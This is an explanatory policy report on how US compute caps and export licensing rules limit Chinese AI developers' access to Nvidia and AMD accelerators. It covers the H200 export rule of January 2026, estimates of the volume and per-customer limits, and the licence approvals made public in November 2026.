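# How Far Compute Caps on AI Chip Sales Limit Chinese Developers' Access to Accelerators

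## How AI chips are counted and how a compute cap works

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the export licences. It first limited how fast a chip sold to China could be. Later rules and proposals also limit how many chips China as a whole, or a single Chinese company, may buy. Such a limit on quantity is called a compute cap, where "compute" means computing capacity.

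Chinese AI developers get chips through imports under a US licence, smuggling, rented machines in data centres abroad, and Chinese manufacturers. By early December 2026 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, had stopped its licensed shipments to China, and the US government had also restricted renting abroad. The effect of a cap on a developer depends on how much the other sources can replace, and estimating that requires a way to add up very different chips.

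### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most of the work in an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. In 2017 Nvidia added special circuits for this step, the first of which performed 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). A modern accelerator has many such circuits side by side, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to them supply the numbers.

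Developers use accelerators in two ways. In training, they run huge amounts of data through a model and adjust its parameters, often billions of them, after each batch. They split each batch among thousands of chips, which have to exchange their results before the next step can begin, so a slow link holds up the whole cluster. Training therefore calls for fast chips in large numbers with fast connections between them. In June 2025 Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 150,000 Nvidia H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). (IFP, the Institute for Progress, is a Washington think tank, and its report warned against selling the H200 to China.)

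Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Each request usually occupies one server or a small group of servers and doesn't depend on other requests, so an operator can spread the work over several sites and use older or slower chips. But when a very large model has to reply very quickly, operators divide it among dozens of chips. Nvidia reported that H200s in poorly connected groups of up to 64 used their processing capacity 3.5 times less efficiently than in groups of eight. Industry experts told IFP that smaller models have little or no such loss.

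### TPP, H100-equivalents and B300-equivalents

The US regulatory unit is total processing performance (TPP). BIS (2023) adopted it in October 2023 in place of an earlier measure that exporters had found hard to calculate. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 counts the two operations in a multiply-accumulate, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. AI chips commonly work with 16, 8 or 4 bits, in formats called FP16, FP8 and FP4. Fewer bits make arithmetic faster but less precise. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

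For the H200, the chip at the centre of the current policy, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion FP8 operations per second. That figure assumes that half of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. TPP counts only dense arithmetic, with no skipping, so the figure is halved to 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, per second. The H200's TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. FP16 gives the same TPP because the chip does half as many operations per second on numbers with twice as many bits.

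With Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, different number formats no longer give the same TPP. The B300, the fastest Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8, for a TPP of 36,000. In FP4 it performs about 13,500 trillion, three times as many with half the bits, for a TPP of 54,000. The regulation uses the higher figure, although a developer who trains in FP8 doesn't benefit from it.

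Analysts mostly measure whole fleets of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, defines a chip's H100e as its peak dense 8-bit operations per second divided by those of one H100. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so it scores exactly 1. IFP instead uses B300-equivalents (B300e) and counts an H200 as 0.44 B300e at FP8. Once developers can make full use of FP4, IFP triples the weight of each B300, which lowers the H200 to about 0.15 B300e.

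The choice of number format can change a policy conclusion. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip available in the United States, the B300, was 23.6 times as fast as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell to China under the rules of early 2025. Permission to sell the H200 cut the gap to 3.54 times. Both ratios compare TPP, which for the B300 is based on its FP4 speed. In FP8, the ratios are about 15 and 2.3. IFP estimates that, with no exports and no smuggling, the American lead in computing power produced in 2026 ranges from 21 times in FP8 to 49 times in FP4 for the same chips.

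In December 2025, when IFP wrote, FP8 was the fairer basis for comparing chips for training, because no flagship model was known to have used FP4 in training. IFP expected more companies to try FP4 during 2026, and the H200's relative value falls as those attempts succeed.

Mixing number formats also distorts comparisons with Huawei, China's leading maker of accelerators. The usual speed given for its Ascend 910C is 800 trillion operations per second in FP16, while the H200's 1,979 trillion is in FP8. Comparing those figures directly makes the American chip look two and a half times as fast, but in the same format it is faster by roughly a quarter to a third.

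The table gives TPP and H100e for the most relevant chips, including AMD's MI325X, the main American rival to the H200, and the two Ascend models that made up most of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025. The values are calculated from speeds published by Nvidia, IFP, and You and colleagues. The MI325X values are upper limits, taken from the ceilings that BIS says the chip falls under. A dash marks a missing figure.

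| Chip | TPP | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | under 21,000 | under 1.33 | 256 | under 6.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000–56,000 | 2.3 | 270 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 4,480–6,400 | 0.28–0.40 | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000–12,800 | 0.76–0.81 | – | about 3.2 |

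### What the units leave out

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP and H100e, but Nvidia claims that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a mid-sized language model, 1.9 times as fast. The H200 is faster because it has more memory and higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic circuits. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. The arithmetic circuits spend much of that time waiting for data, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Llama 2 70B also nearly fills an H100's memory, which leaves little space for the data of users' requests, so the chip can handle only a few at once. In Nvidia's test, the H200 processed 32 requests together and the H100 processed eight. That test was a favourable case for the H200, and for the larger GPT-3 Nvidia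 claims it is 1.6 times as fast.

TPP and H100e are thus a fair guide to training, where processing speed is normally the bottleneck, but a poor guide to inference. The H20 is the extreme case because Nvidia cut its processing speed to fit US limits but left it with ample memory bandwidth. A million H20s count as only 150,000 H100e. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100e throughout but acknowledges that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving users.

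H100-equivalent (H100e) counts also leave out software. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 12% faster than Nvidia's in FP16, but this did little to weaken Nvidia's dominance. They attribute much of that dominance to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which is more efficient than AMD's equivalent and works with more of the tools developers already use. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to faults that are hard to fix, especially in large clusters. If so, a fleet of Huawei's Ascend chips delivers less computing power than its H100e total suggests, though ChinaTalk treats the chips' real performance as an open question.

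### Four kinds of limit

A performance threshold applies to each individual chip. BIS requires a licence for any chip above a certain speed, but a buyer may order as many slower chips as the vendor can supply. Vendors have responded by designing chips that perform just below the threshold.

A total volume cap limits how much all buyers in a country can receive together. It doesn't set who gets the chips, so one large company could take most of them. Much depends on whether officials count chips or computing power. If they count chips, an H20 uses up as much of the allowance as an H200, and buyers will choose the faster H200. If they count total processing performance (TPP), one H200 uses up as much as 6.7 H20s. A company that mainly runs models for users might then do better with H20s, because the cap wouldn't count their memory bandwidth. US rules require exporters to countries with a TPP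 allocation to add up the TPP of every chip in the application, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a trade reference site, checked in August 2026.

A per-customer cap limits what any one Chinese buyer may receive. For the cap to restrict a large developer, officials have to count different vendors' chips together, since a buyer that used up its Nvidia allowance could otherwise turn to AMD. They also have to decide who counts as one customer, because a company with many subsidiaries might order through each of them. If the cap counts units, an MI325X uses the same share of the allowance as an H200, though it has nearly twice the memory.

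A limit on remote access applies to the use of chips rather than their delivery. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that export controls on a chip do not stop a user in China from renting the same chip in a data centre elsewhere. Closing that route means putting obligations on the companies that own and rent out the machines.

One regulation can combine several of these limits. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a TPP ceiling of 21,000, caps sales of each product to China at 50% of the volume shipped to US customers, and requires recipients to screen remote users.

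Whether a cap has any effect depends on whether it is binding, that is, set below what the buyer would otherwise obtain. Take a company that would obtain 60,000 H200s if there were no cap:

- With a cap of 100,000, it still receives 60,000, and the cap is not binding.
- With a cap of 40,000, it receives 40,000, and the cap is binding and withholds 20,000.

A cap reduces a company's purchases only if it is lower than the number of chips the company would otherwise obtain, which may be fewer than it wants. If the company wants 60,000 chips but Chinese authorities let in only 30,000, a cap of 40,000 changes nothing. Similarly, a national cap of 600,000 has no effect on eight companies that may each buy 50,000, because together they can buy only 400,000. The net loss is smaller than the number withheld if a company finds substitutes. One that is refused 20,000 chips but finds the equivalent of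 15,000 through smugglers, cloud providers or Huawei ends up 5,000 short.

### From October 2022 to December 2025

The American rules have relied mainly on performance thresholds, which have changed several times. The dates up to August 2025 come mostly from Del Sozzo and colleagues and from Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

- October 2022: BIS required a licence for chips that reached a processing performance of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This stopped sales of the A100 and H100. Nvidia then offered China the A800 and H800, nearly the same chips with slower links.
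- October 2023: BIS tightened the criteria so that they covered the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia developed the H20.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule, which extended controls to most of the world and introduced allocations by country. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.
- April 2025: The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 and of AMD's equivalent, the MI308.
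- July 2025: The administration reversed itself and told both companies that they could resume.
- August 2025: Newspapers reported that the government would take 15% of the revenue from these sales.
- November 2025: The administration decided against exporting a cut-down Blackwell chip, the B30A, which has about half the B300's performance.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD the MI325X, to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as a legal briefing on JD Supra records. Measured by TPP, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20.

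## What the volume and per-customer caps would allow

On 13 January 2026, BIS issued a rule to implement President Trump's December 2025 announcement. The rule limits the number of chips that China as a whole can receive, but it sets no limit for any single company. The press later reported a proposed limit of 75,000 chips per company, which by most accounts then became a term of individual licences. How many chips Alibaba or DeepSeek could buy depends on which limit is reached first.

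### The January 2026 rule

Before January, BIS reviewed applications to sell chips like the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, so officials refused them in most circumstances. BIS now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000, has a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was on sale in the United States when the new rule came out. The last condition should stop vendors from designing a new chip to fit just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20.

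Applicants have to certify that they meet nine conditions, according to Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, an analysis by lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling. Four of the conditions matter most here:

- Volume: The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application.
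- US supply: The exports may not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- Testing: An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there before export. It may test a sample instead of every chip.
- Buyer checks: The chips may not go to military users, and the buyer must screen its own cloud customers. The exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

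The volume cap applies to each product separately, so the Blackwell chips that US companies have bought in large numbers don't raise the allowance for the H200. News reports left out this detail. For example, Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* put the limit at 50% of "the total amount of chips sold to American customers".

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments to China from other countries and sales to Chinese-owned data centres elsewhere still face a presumption of denial.

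The testing condition also lets the United States collect Trump's 25% fee. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the H200, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before it can send them to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on the H200 and the MI325X. The US Constitution restricts taxes on exports, and CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) suggests that sending the chips through an American laboratory may be a way around that. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank that favours strict controls.) Chips that help build the US technology supply chain are exempt from the tariff.

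BIS can still refuse an application that meets every condition. CNAS regards the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration may change it at any time and approve exports above the 50% limit.

### How many chips 50% permits

The rule sets the volume cap as a percentage rather than a number of chips. Nvidia and AMD don't publish their US sales by model, so analysts have had to estimate them, and their results range from about 800,000 chips to more than two million.

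CNAS started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, and assumed that 85% of them, or 1.7 million, went to US customers. Half of that is 850,000, and adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) used nearly the same sales figure but a US share of 75%, and arrived at 787,500 H200s and 29,600 MI325Xs. It allowed for a total of up to one million in case actual US sales were higher.

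*The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the two million H200s as sales to the United States alone, which puts the cap at one million. It adds that China could also buy a million H100s. The H100 is older than the H200 and below both of the rule's limits, so it would have its own allowance.

The high and low estimates differ mostly because only some count the H100. Saif Khan, a technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, said the rule would allow "about two million advanced AI chips like the H200". *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* reaches the same total when it includes H100s, and CNAS gets 2.3 million H200-equivalents when it counts every eligible chip. The Reuters story that quotes Khan, *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions*, doesn't explain how he reached his figure, but he probably counted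 H100s too.

| Source | Sales assumed | Chips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 2.1 million H200s worldwide, 75% to US customers | 817,000 to 1 million (H200 and MI325X) |
| CNAS | 2 million H200s worldwide, 85% to US customers | 890,000 H200-equivalents (H200 and MI325X) |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million H200s to US customers | 1 million H200s, perhaps 1 million H100s |
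| CNAS, all eligible chips | All newly eligible Nvidia and AMD chips | 2.3 million H200-equivalents |

The lower figures better reflect policy so far. Only the H200 and the MI325X fall under both the rule and the tariff, so the government would collect no fee on H100s and has less reason to license them.

China's allowance will hardly grow. It rises by one H200 for every two shipped to US customers, but US buyers have moved on to Blackwell. Combined worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if every chip sold in that last quarter had been an H200 for a US customer, the allowance would have risen by only 11,500.

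Trump's team also set an upper bound of one million H200s for China, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Nvidia had proposed a much higher number, and many officials wanted a lower one. The bound does not appear in the January rule. If only the H200 and MI325X are for sale, the bound changes little, because the 50% limit already keeps exports to one million or fewer. If the administration began to license H100s, the bound would cut the possible total by half or more.

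The condition on US supply could hold exports below either figure. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more in early 2026. The Institute for Progress found little public evidence that exporting the chips already in stock would leave US customers short. Newly made H200s could reduce US supply, because factories were fully booked. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same type. If the supply of that memory is fixed, making 100,000 new H200s would mean 75,000 fewer B200s for US customers, and those B200s would have 1.7 times the total processing performance of the H200s. Strict enforcement would therefore block newly made H200s and leave roughly 700,000 for China. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that Commerce would find it nearly impossible to prove that an exporter's certification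 was knowingly false, so the condition may have little effect in practice.

### The 75,000-chip limit and its status

Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2 March 2026) reported that US officials had discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's MI325 chips counting towards the same total. Its sources were unnamed, and BIS declined to comment. Some officials thought the overall limit was too loose, because a million H200s in one place would make one of the world's largest supercomputers.

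BIS does not appear to have ever published a per-customer limit, and the January rule contains none. The evidence that officials adopted one comes from a Reuters story of 14 May, published by Khaleej Times as *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Three sources told Reuters that the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Two of the sources said that each could buy up to 75,000 chips under the licensing terms. BIS can set such a limit without a new regulation by writing a quantity into each licence.

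The size of the per-company cap is less certain than its existence. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, gave the allowance in August as up to 100,000 units per company. Officials may have raised the limit between May and August, or one of the reports may be wrong. It is also unclear whether AMD's chips count towards the cap under the actual licences, because the March report described a shared total for Nvidia and AMD, while the May report mentioned only H200s. The calculations below use a cap of 75,000 units per company.

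With that limit, a million chips would require at least 14 buyers, and the CNAS estimate of 850,000 H200s would require at least 12. The ten or so companies that had approval in May could together buy about 750,000, which is less than any of the estimates in the table, so they could not have used the full US allowance for China. Officials apparently then approved more customers or raised the limit, because approvals came to nearly 900,000 chips in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

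The per-customer limit affects the distribution of chips more than the total. Most of the early applications came from a few large technology companies. Four of them could receive a combined 300,000 chips, and the rest of the allowance would go to smaller buyers or remain unused.

### Counting Nvidia and AMD chips together

The 75,000-chip limit covers a company's purchases from all vendors combined. If each vendor had its own limit, a company could buy 75,000 H200s and 75,000 MI325Xs, which together have up to 2.3 times the TPP of the H200s alone.

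In practice, pooling closes a much smaller gap, because the 50% limit also applies to AMD and US customers bought few MI325Xs. The Institute for Progress estimates that the rule lets AMD send China only 29,600 of them. If one company bought them all on top of a full allotment of H200s, its total TPP would rise by about 52%. If two companies split them, each would gain about 26%. For China as a whole, the effect is a few per cent. Pooling would become important if officials made a newer AMD chip eligible and US customers had bought that chip in large numbers.

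Pooling also has to cover more than the H200 and the MI325, the only chips named in the March report. Otherwise, a company that has used up its allotment could still apply for H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s, or for H20s, which are slow but good at running models for users. A licence for H100s would undermine the limit more than anything AMD could supply.

### Counting units or TPP

Under a limit on units, a customer buying MI325Xs can get up to a third more TPP than one buying H200s. A limit on TPP would prevent this. The total TPP of 75,000 H200s is about 1.19 billion, the same as roughly 56,500 MI325Xs. The table compares the two ways of counting, using the chip specifications given earlier. The TPP and bandwidth figures for the MI325X are upper limits.

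| | 75,000 H200s | 75,000 MI325Xs (limit in units) | 56,500 MI325Xs (limit in TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total TPP (billions) | 1.19 | 1.58 | 1.19 |
| Total memory (petabytes) | 10.6 | 19.2 | 14.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (petabytes per second) | 360 | 488 | 367 |

A cap on total processing performance (TPP) removes the AMD buyer's advantage in processing speed and nearly all of the advantage in memory bandwidth. The AMD buyer still gets 37% more memory, which helps with large models.

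No company could get 75,000 MI325Xs under the 50% limit, however. At most, it could buy all 29,600 and fill the rest of its allotment with 45,400 H200s, which would give it 13% more TPP than 75,000 H200s. Less efficient software would offset some of that gain. At present, then, the choice between units and TPP matters less than which chips count at all.

BIS could switch to TPP without collecting new data, because exporters already report it in their licence applications, as the regulations on CustomsMobile show.

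### What 75,000 H200s could train

An H200 can perform at most 989.5 trillion FP16 operations per second. Training never reaches that peak, so the calculation here assumes 35% of it over a run of 90 days:

- Peak speed of 75,000 chips: 75,000 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ = 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second
- Length of the run: 90 days = 7.8 million seconds
- Operations at peak speed: 5.8 × 10²⁶
- Operations at 35% of peak: 2.0 × 10²⁶

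The run would come to 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations at 25% of peak and 2.9 × 10²⁶ at 50%. Training in FP8 with the same efficiency would double the original estimate to 4 × 10²⁶. Extending the run to 180 days would also double it, because a cap on chips limits how fast a company can train but doesn't directly limit the size of the model.

Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company with a full allotment of 75,000 H200s could train a model with ten times as much computation in three months. It would need more than seven months to match Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which is usually estimated at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The Institute for Progress estimates that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, a frontier run in mid-2026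 would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or twelve times what the full allotment can do in 90 days. This is an extrapolation, and developers may have used their extra capacity for something other than larger training runs.

A whole company's capacity gives a similar picture. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users together. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the figures compare directly with the allotment:

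| Developer | Capacity in December 2025 (H100e) | 75,000 H200s as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 4.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 4.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 6.3% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 7.5% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 12.2% |

The estimate of OpenAI's compute has a 90% interval of about 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, so one allotment could be between 3.4% and 6% of the total. An allotment is smaller than the 103,000 H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2023. It would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, while OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025.

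The comparison leaves out any other computing power a Chinese company owns or rents, and Alibaba and ByteDance have a great deal. It also assumes that the company uses all 75,000 chips for one training run. OpenAI, by contrast, used only about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and in 2024 most of its research computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs.

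The limit looks less severe for serving users. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. At that rate, 75,000 chips would serve about 600 million. That is probably too optimistic, because it implies about 8,000 users per chip. If about half of OpenAI's capacity served its roughly one billion users, OpenAI had only about 1,150 users per H100e. DeepSeek's models may need less compute, but the estimate is based on maximum chip speed, so it ignores idle hours and leaves no reserve for peak demand.

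### Whether the limit binds large companies

The limit of 75,000 chips per customer is tight compared with what buyers wanted. Alibaba and ByteDance each told Nvidia privately that they wanted more than 150,000. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s in total, worth about $54 billion at roughly $27,000 each. Ten companies buying 75,000 chips each would get less than 40% of the chips ordered.

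Without it, though, buyers would still have faced the 50% limit. If Nvidia had 850,000 H200s to fill orders for two million and divided them in proportion to order size, each buyer would receive about 42% of its order. A company that ordered 150,000 would get about 64,000, so a limit of 75,000 would not affect it. The limit would affect only orders above about 176,000, or above 150,000 if Nvidia had a million chips to share.

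But Nvidia does not have to allocate chips proportionally. If it served its largest customers first, then without the per-customer limit Alibaba and ByteDance would receive everything they ordered, and the limit would reduce each company's purchase by more than 75,000 chips. This seems more likely than proportional allocation, since a vendor would tend to favor customers it wants to keep.

The demand figures are doubtful. Buyers often order more than they need when they expect a shortage. Most of the early licence requests were also for chips to be used outside China, which the January rule prohibited. Alibaba, for example, applied to put H200s in Malaysian data centres. The companies didn't tell Bloomberg whether they would order as many chips for use in China.

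Later reports suggest lower demand. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July the Chinese government was considering whether to let companies buy 200,000 H200s. That was less than half of what they had requested, so they had requested more than 400,000, far below the two million requested in January. Companies may have trimmed their requests to what they thought Beijing would accept. If Beijing allowed only 200,000, the American per-customer cap would constrain only a company that received more than 37% of them.

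The limit had no effect in the first half of 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

### Whether it binds smaller developers

At $27,000 per chip, a full allotment costs about $2 billion, not including servers, buildings and power. A developer with $500 million to spend on chips could buy about 18,500, a quarter of the limit. Most Chinese AI start-ups would run out of money long before they reached the limit.

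DeepSeek is the hardest case to judge. It was on Beijing's list of possible H200 buyers in July. James reports, from unconfirmed leaks, that it wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and received 16,000. If these were Ascend 910Cs, it wanted about 150,000 to 160,000 H100e, or twice the limit of 75,000 H200s. If they were the older 910Bs, it wanted 56,000 to 80,000 H100e, close to the limit. Either way, it would have received the equivalent of 13,000 H200s at most, so 75,000 would be a very large increase.

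The limit could still hurt small developers indirectly, because many of them rent their chips from the companies it does restrict. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said in November 2025 that when AI chips are scarce, Tencent uses them itself before renting them out. A cloud company that receives 75,000 chips instead of 150,000 may therefore first cut the capacity it rents to others, which would leave start-ups short of chips even though none had come near its own limit.

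### Who counts as a customer, and for how long

The press reports use "companies" and "customers" without defining them. The January rule uses "ultimate parent", meaning the company at the top of a corporate group, but only to decide whether a buyer or remote user counts as Chinese. BIS could also apply the limit to each ultimate parent, adding up the purchases of all its subsidiaries. If it counted each legal entity separately, a group with five subsidiaries could apply for 375,000 chips, and the limit would have little effect.

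Even the stricter test depends on knowing who owns whom, and buyers have hidden that before. According to CNAS, researchers found in 2024 that Huawei had probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million TSMC-made chips. A test based on control would also treat a company and a start-up it works closely with as two customers if the company owns only a minority stake. Buyers may order directly from Nvidia or through approved intermediaries such as Lenovo and Foxconn, so BIS has to add up each final buyer's orders from both channels.

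Cloud resale is a larger problem. Suppose that ByteDance buys its full allotment of 75,000 H200s and then rents 50,000 more from a cloud company that has bought its own 75,000. ByteDance now has the use of 125,000 chips, and nobody has exceeded a limit on purchases. The January rule requires exporters to list the intended remote users, which gives BIS some of the information it would need to stop this. But the list is meant to keep out military users, and the rule doesn't limit how much one commercial user may rent. BIS would have to count rented chips against the renter's allotment and rely on Chinese cloud companies to report them honestly. CNAS considers such reporting unrealistic where it conflicts with the wishes of the Chinese government.

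The reports also don't give a period for the per-customer limit of 75,000. It could be cumulative, like the 50% limit, which counts everything since the product's first US shipment, or it could reset every year or with every licence. BIS generally limits a licence to the quantity on the purchase order, so a company that wanted more chips would have to apply again, and officials would then have to decide whether its earlier purchases count towards the limit.

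After three years, a company could have bought 225,000 chips under an annual limit but only 75,000 under a cumulative one. The larger total would be enough for a cluster bigger than the 200,000 H100s and H200s that xAI had in Colossus in June 2025, though the chips would by then be two or more generations old. Under a cumulative limit, the company's position would weaken every year. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If it only tripled in 2026, 75,000 H200s would fall from 4.3% of OpenAI's capacity to about 1.4% by the end of the year.

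## Licences, sales and import approvals on record

Reports on China's chip imports often conflate four counts: chips the US has licensed, chips a vendor has sold, chips delivered to Hong Kong, and chips Chinese authorities have allowed onto the mainland. By May 2026 the US had licensed about 880,000 chips, but by November perhaps a tenth of that number had reached the mainland. Deliveries to Hong Kong need a separate count because the city has its own customs, while US export law treats it as part of China. A chip stored there has therefore already required a US licence, but still needs Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

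### The H20 in 2025

There was a similar gap between licences and deliveries a year earlier with the H20, the chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The administration reversed itself in July and granted licences in August. By then Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20, and they urged companies not to buy it.

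Nvidia earned only about $60 million under the August licences. According to a summary of its November 2025 earnings call by the software company VectorShift, the large orders Nvidia had expected never came, which managers blamed on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Even at an assumed price of $10,000 per chip, $60 million buys 6,000 H20s, or about 900 H100e.

AMD reported about $390 million in sales to China of the MI308, its equivalent of Nvidia's H20, for the last quarter of 2025. That was more than six times what Nvidia earned from the H20 under its licences. AMD forecast about $100 million in MI308 sales to China for the following quarter. Beijing's pressure may therefore have fallen mainly on Nvidia.

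### What Washington licensed

After President Trump opened the way for H200 sales to China in December 2025, licences came slowly. In February 2026 BIS allowed Nvidia to ship small numbers of the chips to specific customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

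Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell chips to China. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The published tables are dated 11 May, so they leave out later approvals. By that date BIS had approved 21 of 54 applications, returned nine without a decision and refused one, and it was still reviewing 23, according to a Russian article, *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026).

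Much of the gap between requests and approvals comes from five applications for data centres in Southeast Asia. In these, Nvidia asked to send more than 1.1 million chips to units of ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all five. The remaining requests cover about 2.3 million chips, including AMD's, and BIS had approved somewhat under 40% of them. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million H200s by January, which is close to the 2.3 million requested. The January figure therefore looks like a fair count of what companies asked for, though they might not have bought that many.

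Eastland and Ford (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, that Alibaba received 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while Tencent, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD each received everything they requested. The table combines their figures with other press accounts of the licences, including EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The last row is the remainder of the 879,868 total.

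| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD, Li Auto and Great Wall Motor (cars) | at least 4,000 | – | 17,060 |
| Buyers not named in these accounts | – | – | 270,028 |

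No named buyer has licences for more than 75,000 chips from any one vendor, which fits the reported limit per customer. But ByteDance and Tencent were each approved for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD. The Nvidia approvals were for Beijing Bytedance Technology and Tencent Technology, and the AMD approvals were for wholly owned subsidiaries of the two groups. BIS must have either given each vendor a separate limit or treated subsidiaries as separate customers. We can't tell which from these cases, because the Nvidia and AMD approvals differ in both vendor and legal entity.

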